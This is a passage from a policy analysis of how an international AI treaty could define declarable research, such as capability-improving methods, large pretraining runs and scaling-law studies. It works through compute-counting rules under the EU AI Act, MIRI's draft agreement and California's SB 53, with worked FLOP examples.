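The paper's notes on Article VIII do not resolve this. They say the ban has to extend to any work that could make training more efficient or AI more capable, which is close to the book version. A government that checked the notes for the meaning of "dramatically" would find support for a reading in which the word hardly matters.

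The phrase "toward superintelligent performance" is harder to apply than the two adverbs. The paper describes superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and researchers disagree about whether present methods could ever produce it. A researcher who thinks they can't might honestly conclude that improving a model's mathematical ability does not lead toward superintelligence, and so not declare the work, while a colleague in another country declares the same work.

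The exemption for applications also leaves the hardest cases open. It covers research on specific applications only if the research does not advance general cognitive capabilities, which is close to the question the researcher started with. If the hospital team found that its new training method also made a language model better at law and physics, the work would no longer be exempt, despite its medical purpose. The article lists "scientific discovery" as an example of a specific application, and AI research is itself a science. A system built to discover better training methods could therefore count as a specific application, but it would not be exempt if those methods advanced general capabilities.

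Neither version mentions data in its restriction on general methods. A laboratory that collects better training examples might reasonably say that it has improved the data, not the training method. In his later paper on verification, Scher acknowledges that data improvements may be hard to define and classify. He suggests limiting the share of AI-generated data, the models that may produce it, or the subjects it covers. Each of these limits applies to something a laboratory can count or name, rather than to an effect.

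MIRI's draft leaves the remaining doubts to an international body that would interpret and revise the categories. A research declaration could do the same, but its wording would still have to be clear enough to apply to the thousands of projects that nobody refers to that body.

### Judging an effect in advance

Both versions of Article VIII cover improvements that "would" have a certain effect, so a researcher has to predict an experiment's result before running it. Scher notes that predicting the downstream effects of research is inherently difficult. One laboratory might declare every idea it hopes will work, while another declares only the few it has already confirmed.

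*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a 2025 forum post, criticizes bans on whatever AI could lead to human extinction. It argues that a law has to apply before the harm occurs, so it should name measurable precursors. The post cites limits from nuclear arms control, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometers. These precedents are weaker than they look, because the IAEA uses the 8-kilogram figure to plan inspections and the missile figures come from an export-control arrangement. The general point is still sound, and it is a more serious problem for a definition that applies only once the result has occurred, like Miotti's, than for one based on what the research would do.

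Under a rule modeled on the IAEA's first question, the team would assume that its new method works. The team could then say that the method would reduce compute, but still not by how much. The book version is easier to apply at this stage because it doesn't require an estimate of the reduction's size.

American rules on dangerous biological research offer another solution. Under a 2024 federal policy, a scientist roughly has to ask whether a project involves a covered pathogen or toxin, whether it is reasonably anticipated to produce one of several named outcomes (such as easier transmission or resistance to a vaccine), and whether the result could do serious harm. A review body at the scientist's institution then checks the answers.

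On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order defines this as research that could have significant societal consequences and that seeks or achieves one of several listed outcomes. Whether a replacement policy took effect in 2026 is unconfirmed.

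The biological wording improves on "would" in two ways. "Reasonably anticipated" refers to what an informed scientist would expect, so a laboratory can't escape it by waiting for results. "Seeks or achieves" covers an experiment because of its aim, and also covers an unexpected result once it appears. In 2001, for example, Australian scientists reported that they had added a gene to the mousepox virus while trying to make mice infertile, and had produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. An honest declaration made before the experiment would not have listed that outcome.

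The comparison is less encouraging on over-inclusion. Few biologists set out to make a virus spread more easily, so a definition based on that aim covers a small number of unusual projects. Much of the research at a frontier AI company aims to improve capability or efficiency. Replacing "would" with "seeks" would make Article VIII easier to apply, but a company might then have to declare nearly every experiment it ran.

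Biologists can also name the organism and the trait they expect to change. An AI laboratory can name the model, but "capability" covers everything from translating Latin to designing chips. Naming the capabilities that matter would bring an effect-based definition closer to the biological one, but it would weaken the definition's main advantage, which is that it doesn't have to foresee how the technology will develop.

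### Performer: who carries out the work

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop it rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as an individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They stress that the figure is an illustration and that a law could count spending on compute instead.

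They compare AI to finance, where products change quickly and American regulators often set requirements by the size or type of institution. AI models also change quickly, but the list of companies that can afford to build the best ones changes slowly. They estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies, so a treaty could list them by name, and each would know it was covered before starting an experiment.

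The spending threshold still requires a definition of the research. Ball and Ramakrishnan define it as activity intended to develop or train advanced models with the "express or foreseeable aim" of enabling them to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with abilities comparable to or beyond those of a typical human. This is as vague as parts of Article VIII, but the vagueness matters less here because a few doubtful projects can change whether a company is covered only if its spending is close to $1 billion. A company that spends $10 billion a year on AI is covered whether or not it counts them.

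Accounting rules would matter more in a treaty than in a national law. Suppose a company buys $3 billion worth of chips that it expects to use for four years. It crosses the threshold immediately if it counts the full price in the year of purchase, but may stay below if it spreads the cost evenly and records $750 million a year. Salaries and electricity prices also differ between countries, so $1 billion may buy more research in Hangzhou than in San Francisco. A state laboratory might use government computers without paying for them.

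A company could also divide its work among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that regulation could target closely related groups of entities, but their sample wording refers only to an individual or entity. A treaty would need a rule for adding up the spending of companies under common control, and probably that of a state's own institutes.

Even with such rules, the definition would determine only who has to report. A frontier company runs many experiments, from major changes in training to minor bug fixes, and a declaration that covered all of them would make the important ones hard to find. A university group with a few chips would have nothing to report, even if it found a better method than any of the companies. A performer-based threshold is therefore more useful for exempting small organizations than for choosing which projects large ones must declare.

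Whether the threshold counts people or money also matters. *The Closing Window* warns that restrictions focused on human researchers would become far less effective if AI systems could automate AI research. A company with 20 employees and thousands of AI agents would fall below most limits on staff numbers but would still have to pay for the chips the agents run on.

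## Large-scale pretraining experiments

A treaty could define this category in one sentence by requiring states to declare every pretraining run that its developer expects to use more than a stated number of FLOP. This is the clearest of the six candidates because a laboratory can calculate whether it has anything to report, without relying on terms that researchers would disagree about, such as a "dramatic" improvement.

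Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement for MIRI limits training by FLOP, cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They argue that numerical caps prevent disputes about how to read qualitative wording. But even with a clear cap, the two governments argued for years about how to estimate the size of each other's explosions, and the treaty entered into force only in 1990.

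The European Union's AI Act already relies on developers being able to estimate a model's training compute before the run starts. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross a compute threshold. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell companies to make the estimate before the main pretraining run and to report it to two significant figures, with an explanation of the method. The notification brings safety duties but doesn't forbid the run. It is therefore close to a treaty declaration, except that a company owes it to a regulator, and only for models that the company puts on the European market.

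### One training run against five thresholds

Suppose a laboratory pretrains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The rule C = 6ND gives its training compute:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

On 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated peak, the run takes about 18 days. The laboratory may have to report it to an outside party, depending on which legal text applies.

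MIRI's draft has one threshold for monitoring and another for prohibition. The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which is still the figure in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as amended up to 27 July 2026. The Commission's guidelines add a lower threshold for deciding whether a model is "general-purpose". California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers signed in September 2025, uses 10^26 FLOP.

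| Threshold (FLOP) | Text | What follows above it | The 6.3 × 10^24 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft | The state must report the run, and inspectors must approve it, before it starts | Above, by 630 times |
| 10^23 | Commission guidelines | A model that generates language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose | Above, by 63 times |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft | The run is prohibited | Above, by 6.3 times |
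| 10^25 | EU AI Act | The law presumes "high-impact capabilities", and the company must notify the Commission | Below, at 63% |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | The model counts as a frontier model | Below, at 6.3% |

MIRI's draft would prohibit the run, which is too small to trigger the European notification requirement or the Californian law. The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 10,000, mostly because the texts have different aims. MIRI wants to halt progress, so it set its prohibition threshold below the compute used to train existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and they describe such models as near the frontier in 2025. The European and Californian laws are meant to identify a few of the most advanced models.

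A research declaration can't use one of these numbers unchanged, because it is meant to cover experiments, which are usually much smaller than the models they lead to.

### Where one run ends

MIRI's draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters. This definition identifies which activity counts but leaves unclear where one process ends and the next begins. The Commission avoids the problem by counting compute per model instead of per run. The count for a model that starts from existing weights includes the compute used to produce those weights.

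Suppose the laboratory finishes its 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP run and, six months later, continues training from the saved weights for another 5 × 10^24. Neither run reaches 10^25 alone, but the Commission adds them together, so the total is 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP and the laboratory must notify. The Commission also adds the compute of two separately trained models if their weights are merged.

Counting inherited compute suits finished models better than experiments. If the researchers make ten copies of the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP model and continue training each on a different mix of data, using 10^22 FLOP per copy, each copy's cumulative total is 6.31 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a reporting threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the laboratory would file ten more declarations for work that added less than 2% to the original compute. MIRI's draft instead sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which applies only to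 the new computation, and treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

A workable rule for research would require a laboratory to declare a model once, and again only when new training on the model and its descendants totals more than the threshold. The ten copies would then need no new declarations, but the second run of 5 × 10^24 would need one. A laboratory also couldn't avoid a declaration by splitting a long run into short ones. The rule would still miss groups of small models that are each trained from scratch, which is mainly a problem for scaling-law studies.

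Work repeated after a failure also needs a rule, and the guidelines do not mention it. Their general principle of counting whatever contributed to the model's capabilities suggests leaving out the steps lost in the failure. But a laboratory that works from its chip records would probably include them. If 5% of the example run had to be repeated, the two totals would differ by about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would matter only if they were close to a threshold.

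Abandoned runs are more important. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP on an unfamiliar network design and then gives up has no model to notify, so it has nothing to report under European law, yet a research declaration is meant to cover such work. The duty to declare should depend on the compute the company plans to use, or on what it has used if that is higher, and it should still apply if the run fails.

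### Which operations count

The Commission's guidelines are the most detailed existing answer to this question. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

| Computation | Does it count toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and the developer's later training of the model | Yes |
| Training the weights that the model started from | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data later discarded | Yes |
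| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model for abilities or faults | No |
| Exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data, which is training material that a model has generated, can change the result a great deal. Suppose 3 trillion of the example model's 15 trillion tokens came from another model with 400 billion parameters, and that the laboratory generated 6 trillion tokens and threw half of them away. At 2 operations per parameter for each generated token, the additional compute is:

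2 × (400 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The total rises to 1.11 × 10^25, and the company must notify. If someone else had published the same 3 trillion tokens, the total would be 6.3 × 10^24 and the company would not have to notify, although the two models would be identical. The Commission exempts public data because a developer may not be able to tell it from other text on the internet. This is sensible, but it means the total doesn't measure only what the model learned.

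MIRI's draft appears to exclude data generation, since generating text does not change any parameters. That is probably the better choice for a declaration of pretraining experiments. The threshold would apply to pretraining alone, and the form could have separate lines for synthetic data and later training. A laboratory would then know whether it had to file even if it had not yet decided how much post-training to do. Reinforcement learning is harder to count because it mixes generation with training, and it needs its own rule.

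The guidelines also use two meanings of "training compute". For the 10^25 threshold, companies count the cumulative total. For the 10^23 threshold, they count only computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters, which excludes the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Chinese and American officials who both cited "the European counting rule" could therefore mean different things.

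**Number formats** are easier to settle. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. MIRI's draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer who trains in 8-bit can't halve the total by converting it to 16-bit. The two rules agree on 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. They could differ on 32-bit training, where one operation might count as two, but MIRI's draft doesn't give a conversion rate. A treaty could refer to "operations" instead of "floating-point operations", since chips can also do integer arithmetic and someone might argue that it doesn't count as floating-point.

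**Mixture-of-experts models** can cause a larger error, because only their active parameters should count. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, of which 20 billion handle any one token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Using the total in C = 6ND gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold, while using the active parameters gives 1.8 × 10^24, well below it. The guidelines offer the formula with total parameters only for some dense models, in which every parameter handles every token. For other models, developers multiply the number of passes through the network by the operations performed in each pass, which gives the lower figure. A treaty should state explicitly that only active parameters count, since the mistake is easy to make and in this example inflates the result twentyfold.

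Developers can also calculate compute from their hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

In this formula, N is the number of chips (not parameters, as in C = 6ND), L is the running time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip and U is the average share of that speed in use. For 10,000 H100 chips running for 18 days at 40%, with a rated peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, it gives about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 6.3 × 10^24 from the first method. The match between the two results depends on the developer reporting U honestly. Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them, which can add up to a third to the operations the chips perform. The Commission does not count these repeated operations, so a developer who works from hardware records has to subtract them.

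The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes that the estimate is accurate to within 30%. An honest company could therefore report a run of between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP as either above or below the European threshold. This margin would be troubling in a ban, but in a declaration it means that a few borderline runs may go unreported, and a laboratory can avoid suspicion by reporting them anyway.

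### Separating experiments from products

Final training runs use only a small part of the computing that goes into AI development. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that 9.6% of this went to the final runs for the models released from that work, excluding the trial runs that prepared for them. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public.

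These figures are rough. The one for OpenAI relies on investor documents that projected the last quarter of the year, and on Epoch AI's assumption that the company was spreading its research costs over two years. All three figures measure spending, not FLOP, and chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. The remaining 77% to 90% also includes synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released, so only some of it is pretraining experiments. Even so, final runs account for well under half of the spending at all three companies.

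The Commission deliberately excludes exploratory research that leads to more efficient training, because its purpose is to measure a product. A research treaty that copied this exclusion would miss much of the work it was supposed to reveal. The treaty should use the European rules for counting operations, but not the list of exempt activities.

The threshold would also have to be much lower to cover trial runs. Epoch AI puts the training compute of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, at between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A trial run at one-hundredth of that size would use between 10^23 and 5 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the European threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on at least 40,000 H100 chips for at least 90 days. At 40% of peak speed, those minimums come to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so a trial at one-hundredth of that size would use a little over 10^24 FLOP.

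A reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP would catch all of these trials, but also some fairly ordinary models. The Commission calculated the compute of eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and most used between 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A threshold of 10^22 would start to catch many universities. The Commission first proposed 10^22 for its own test of a general-purpose model and raised it to 10^23 after a public consultation, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted. Several of the models below 10^23 in the Commission's earlier list came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it decided that they were not the kind of model the law was meant to cover.

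A threshold of 10^23 FLOP looks like a reasonable starting point for a treaty, though the evidence for it is thin. Epoch AI's estimates do not break down OpenAI's experiments by size, so nobody outside the company can say how many the threshold would cover.

A treaty that covered research runs but not product runs could be hard to apply, because a laboratory's intentions can change. It may release a trial model that turned out unexpectedly well, or shelve one it had planned to sell. The AI Act also distinguishes research from products. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

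Company accounts don't offer a better dividing line. Epoch AI could not establish how OpenAI distinguishes "training" from "research" compute, so it combined them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic runs its computing as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose the split between training, research and serving customers. Tom's Hardware could estimate only that training, research and internal use together took at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026.

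The simplest solution is for a state to declare every pretraining run above the threshold, whether it is for research or a product, and give its purpose on the form. This would add a small number of product runs, which other governments would want to know about anyway.

### Weather and protein models

A weather agency might use 10^24 FLOP to train a neural network that can only forecast rain and wind, using decades of measurements from satellites and ground stations. Under a threshold of 10^23 FLOP based only on compute, the agency would have to declare the run as frontier AI research. MIRI's draft agreement would also cover the run, because its definition of a training run applies to any AI. The agreement's technical body could grant exemptions, and the draft mentions self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples, but someone would have to request an exemption for the weather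 model.

The Commission uses almost the same example in its guidelines and reaches the opposite result. A model of weather or physical systems trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose, because it can't generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can do any of these must also be able to competently perform a wide range of tasks, so a system that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, however much compute its training used.

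The second question works less well for a declaration because a laboratory may not know how many tasks a model can perform until after training. Even the first question is awkward for a protein model. Such models learn from amino acid sequences, which biologists write as strings of letters, and they predict missing letters much as a language model predicts words. An official could reasonably wonder whether these sequences are text. The problem could arise in practice, since EvolutionaryScale, an American company, reported using more than 10^24 FLOP to train its protein model ESM3 in 2024.

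The type of training data would be a better test, because a developer chooses the data before the run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A treaty could instead use the type of data to exempt runs that include no human language or computer code. The weather agency and the developer of a pure protein model would then have nothing to declare. A model trained on protein sequences and a library of biology papers would not qualify, and probably shouldn't, because it may learn to answer general scientific questions. The drafters would have to set a maximum share of text, so that trivial amounts, such as the labels in a protein database, would not rule out an exemption.

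The exemption is worth an extra sentence in the treaty because weather and protein models would lengthen the list of declared runs while adding little information about frontier AI. The harm without any exemption would be modest, since the agency would fill in one form for each large model.

### When methods need less compute

The main objection to a fixed compute threshold is that it covers fewer of the models that matter as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, a capability that now takes slightly more compute than the European threshold could take far less than the threshold within three years. They accept that models trained just below their own limit will become more capable, potentially much more so.

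The newest model doesn't always have the largest training run. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, although OpenAI had increased it about a hundredfold with each earlier whole-numbered generation. Epoch AI considers this an exception that GPT-6 was unlikely to repeat. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) focus on pretraining, but they describe its size as only "sometimes" a proxy for risk and expect that agreements may later have to cover post-training or the use of finished models.

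The objection is most damaging when a threshold is supposed to identify dangerous models. A declaration of large experiments shows only that a laboratory is committing a lot of computing to pretraining. That is useful to know even if another laboratory has found a method that needs less computing, although the declaration would not cover that method.

The usual reply is that governments can revise the threshold. The European Commission has been slow to do this, although European law makes it fairly easy. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technological change makes this necessary, and the Commission can do so without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that the Commission would brief member states on an update that September. The following April,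 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged it to. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July.

Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change, so a lasting revision would need both governments to agree.

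The parties would also have to agree on whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time. France and Germany wanted the European threshold raised to reduce the burden on their own companies. Raising it fits the AI Act, which is concerned with whichever models are most advanced at the time, because the largest training runs keep growing. But a government worried about a particular capability, such as designing a weapon, would want the threshold lowered each year as that capability came to require less compute. A single threshold can't do both, so a treaty has to state whether it is tracking the most advanced models or a fixed capability.

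The compute threshold for declaring an experiment should track the frontier. The parties could automatically set it at, say, 1% of the largest run that any of them declared in the previous year. If the largest run used 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^24. But the leading country's largest run would then determine what the others had to report. If an American company trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, a Chinese laboratory could run experiments of up to 10^25 the next year without declaring them. A fixed maximum for the threshold would prevent this, but the parties would have to renegotiate it as methods improved.

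## Scaling-law studies

In a scaling-law study, a laboratory fits a curve to the results of small training runs to forecast how a much larger model would perform. It needs the forecast because it can usually afford to train the large model only once. The small runs can together use a lot of computing, even if each one is too small to declare.

### How researchers fit a scaling law

The method for language models goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured each one's loss, a number that falls as the model gives more probability to the correct next token. The loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew, and with enough data and training, each doubling of the number of parameters cut it by about 5%.

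Two years later, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss. N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before.

- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word comes next in a text.
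- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. It shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text. It shrinks as D grows.

Researchers find the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) by adjusting them until the formula matches the measured losses as closely as possible. DeepMind's software stopped adjusting too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the constants to E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. These give the following predictions for a small model and a large one:

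| | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| A/N^α | 0.357 | 0.082 |
| B/D^β | 0.356 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.530 | 1.974 |

The larger model is Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained to test its forecast. Since C = 6ND, the same amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra compute to increase model size. DeepMind's curves, some of them based on runs of no more than 3 × 10^21 FLOP, suggested increasing size and text equally. DeepMind used them to predict that a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters would do better than Gopher, its earlier model with 280 billion, if trained with the same compute. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

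Laboratories still work this way, with more elaborate formulas. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company StepFun trained about 1,000 models, using roughly 3 million H100 hours. The resulting formula predicted the performance of a 25.1-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%, although the largest model used to fit it had about 6 billion parameters.

### Why a per-run threshold misses these studies

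Many small runs can add up to a large total without any of them reaching the threshold, as StepFun's published data show. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta's research laboratory, fitted new formulas to 302 of StepFun's runs. These runs took about 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP in total, but none took more than 4.1 × 10^21. MIRI's draft agreement leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP free of oversight, so StepFun could have done all 302 without reporting anything. It would have had to report the 25.1-billion-parameter model that it trained to check the forecast, which took at least 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP.

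The draft might still cover the small runs, because its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as how strongly each error changes the weights. If model size counts as a hyperparameter, the 302 runs are a single search of 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP; otherwise, they are 302 separate runs. Scher and colleagues do not say which reading they intend.

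How much research a per-run threshold misses at the frontier depends on how far laboratories are willing to extrapolate. In one of its fits, DeepMind extrapolated to Gopher's budget, which was about 190 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. A laboratory that extrapolated by the same factor to a run of 10^26 FLOP would need trial runs of about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would exceed a threshold of 10^23. But OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. At that ratio, no trial run would have to exceed 10^22 FLOP. Forecasts become less certain the further they extrapolate, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates with simulated runs, so some laboratories will probably still pay for larger trials.

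### Adding up a project's compute

A treaty could require laboratories to declare any project whose training runs total more than 10^22 FLOP. They would count the compute for each run as they do now and add up the figures, without having to decide whether the project was a scaling-law study.

They would still have to decide what to add. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) reports that its language-model experiments took roughly 39,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours, including an allowance for debugging and repeated runs. The upper figure is 28% above the lower one, even though the team was estimating its own finished work.

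The boundaries of a project are also easy to move. If StepFun had divided the 302 runs equally among six teams, each team would have used about 8.3 × 10^21 FLOP and would not have had to declare anything. A treaty could prevent this by adding up all of an organization's runs, but then every frontier company would be over the threshold almost permanently, because a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed performs 10^22 operations in about 42 minutes.

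Scaling-law studies are also starting to need less compute. Most of the compute in a typical study goes into training the largest models on the most text. Videau and colleagues left these runs out, training only small models on varying amounts of text and larger models on very little. On the StepFun data, this reduced the compute from 5.0 × 10^22 to 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The average error on the largest test runs was 1.5%, compared with 2.3% for the full set, though errors rose slightly on some test runs that required less extrapolation. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would cover the full study but not the reduced one, even though a laboratory could plan a large model with either.

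### Defining the study by its design

A definition could instead cover studies in which researchers carry out a planned series of training runs that differ in model size, data or compute, and intend to fit the results to predict a larger run. The researchers know before the first run starts that this is their plan. The definition should also last as formulas change, since it doesn't mention one. Videau and colleagues, for example, propose a formula that raises part of DeepMind's to a further power, and the definition would also cover a study that used it.

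Honest laboratories would disagree mainly about whether to declare tuning runs. *Tune As You Scale* (2023) describes CARBS, a program that searches for good training settings. In one test it used 340 runs to tune 19 settings of a language model, and the same runs produced scaling laws very similar to DeepMind's. A team would have to declare those runs if it wanted the scaling laws but not if it wanted only the settings, even though it would get the same information either way.

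The larger problem is over-inclusion. Students use this standard design, and so do scientists with no interest in language models.

### Defining the study by its purpose

The treaty could cover only scaling-law studies that a laboratory does to plan a training run large enough to be declared. The IAEA similarly asks what a project would be good for if it succeeded. The treaty would then exclude the scaling-law study for *MiniLingua* (2025), an open model for European languages, because its developers were planning a model with only 1 billion parameters.

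A study's purpose is harder to establish when the laboratory hasn't yet decided on a large training run, and others may use the results regardless of that purpose. Kaplan and colleagues presented their work as a general study of language models, and an honest declarant could have called it basic research. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues write that it led the field to train larger and larger models.

The size of the run that a study predicts would be an unreliable substitute for researchers' intentions in a treaty definition, because researchers who have a formula can put any number into it. Hoffmann and colleagues include an estimate for a model with 10 trillion parameters, which would take 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, or more than 20,000 times Gopher's compute. A university group could exceed almost any threshold by adding a similar row to a table.

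| Test | Total compute | Design | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest declarants apply it alike | Only with rules on what a project includes | Mostly, but not for tuning | Often not, until a large run is planned |
| Works before results are known | Yes, from the planned total | Yes | Yes, if the large run is already planned |
| Catches the right work | Misses cheap studies and catches unrelated runs | Catches student projects and other sciences | Best aimed, but misses general studies that others use |
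| Lasts as methods change | No, because studies are getting cheaper | Yes | Yes, if the threshold for large runs is kept current |

### University studies, published data and other sciences

Suppose a university group trains 50 models, the largest of which has 300 million parameters and is trained on 6 billion tokens. No run exceeds 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, and the whole study takes less than 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could do in about 16 days. The group would have to declare the study under a definition based on design. It would not have to under the other two definitions, unless a frontier company had commissioned the study to plan a large run.

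Leaving out all such studies carries some risk, because small models can be informative. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws hold even at a few million parameters if researchers tune the models carefully, though it advises caution in extrapolating them. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and uses it to predict results for models with up to 600 million. Even those are far smaller than frontier models, so the risk seems small.

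Some researchers fit scaling laws without training any models themselves. Besiroglu and colleagues took 240 data points from a figure in DeepMind's paper, using the position and color of each dot. Software can now do much of this automatically. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a program that recovered 115 points from another of the paper's figures in a single pass. Other researchers start from public models. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits laws to the five smallest sizes in Pythia, a public collection of language models, and predicts the three largest.

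This desk work can have large consequences. For a model of Chinchilla's size, 70 billion parameters, DeepMind's faulty constants implied training on about 4.9 trillion tokens (70 per parameter), while the corrected constants implied about 1.4 trillion (20 per parameter). A total-compute definition would not require anyone to declare the correction, but a purpose-based definition would require a laboratory to declare it if the laboratory used it to plan a frontier run, even if an employee did the work on a laptop in an afternoon. The treaty should exclude such cases by covering only training runs that the declarant carries out or commissions. Governments would lose little if this analysis went undeclared, because it used public data and any of them could repeat it.

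A weather agency planning a very large forecasting model might first train a series of small ones. Physicists have already done something similar. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a law to particle-physics models trained with less than 10^19 FLOP each. It then predicts, to within 1%, the loss of five larger models that used up to 113 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) does much the same with 72 models that generate driving videos. All of these series fit the design definition, but the exemption for single large runs without human language or computer code could also cover series of small runs.

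If a treaty did include the category, the best wording would probably combine parts of all three definitions: a planned series of pretraining runs on human language or code that takes more than 10^22 FLOP in total and that the developer intends to use to predict a larger run. This would cover StepFun's study and leave out the university group, the physicists and anyone who refits published data. It would also leave out a version of StepFun's study that used the method that needs less compute.

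### Early notice of a large run

Scaling-law studies would be worth declaring mainly because they often come before a large training run, so other governments would have more time to react. But under a yearly declaration like the Additional Protocol's, a study in June and a large run in September would appear in the same report. To get any warning, the parties would need reports before the work starts. MIRI's draft already requires such advance reports for large runs.

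Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a laboratory often knows its compute budget in advance, because it knows how many chips it will have and for how long. A scaling-law study helps it decide how to divide that budget between model size and training text. The laboratory could therefore declare the large run, with an approximate FLOP figure, at about the time it starts the study's small runs. A treaty could require this by setting a notice period, without defining a scaling-law study.

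The studies would also be an unreliable warning of a frontier run. StepFun released its models and data for other researchers to use, and if it had declared its study, a government that took the declaration as a sign that such a run was imminent could easily have been wrong. And a laboratory can plan a large run from an old or published scaling curve, in which case it would have no new study to declare.

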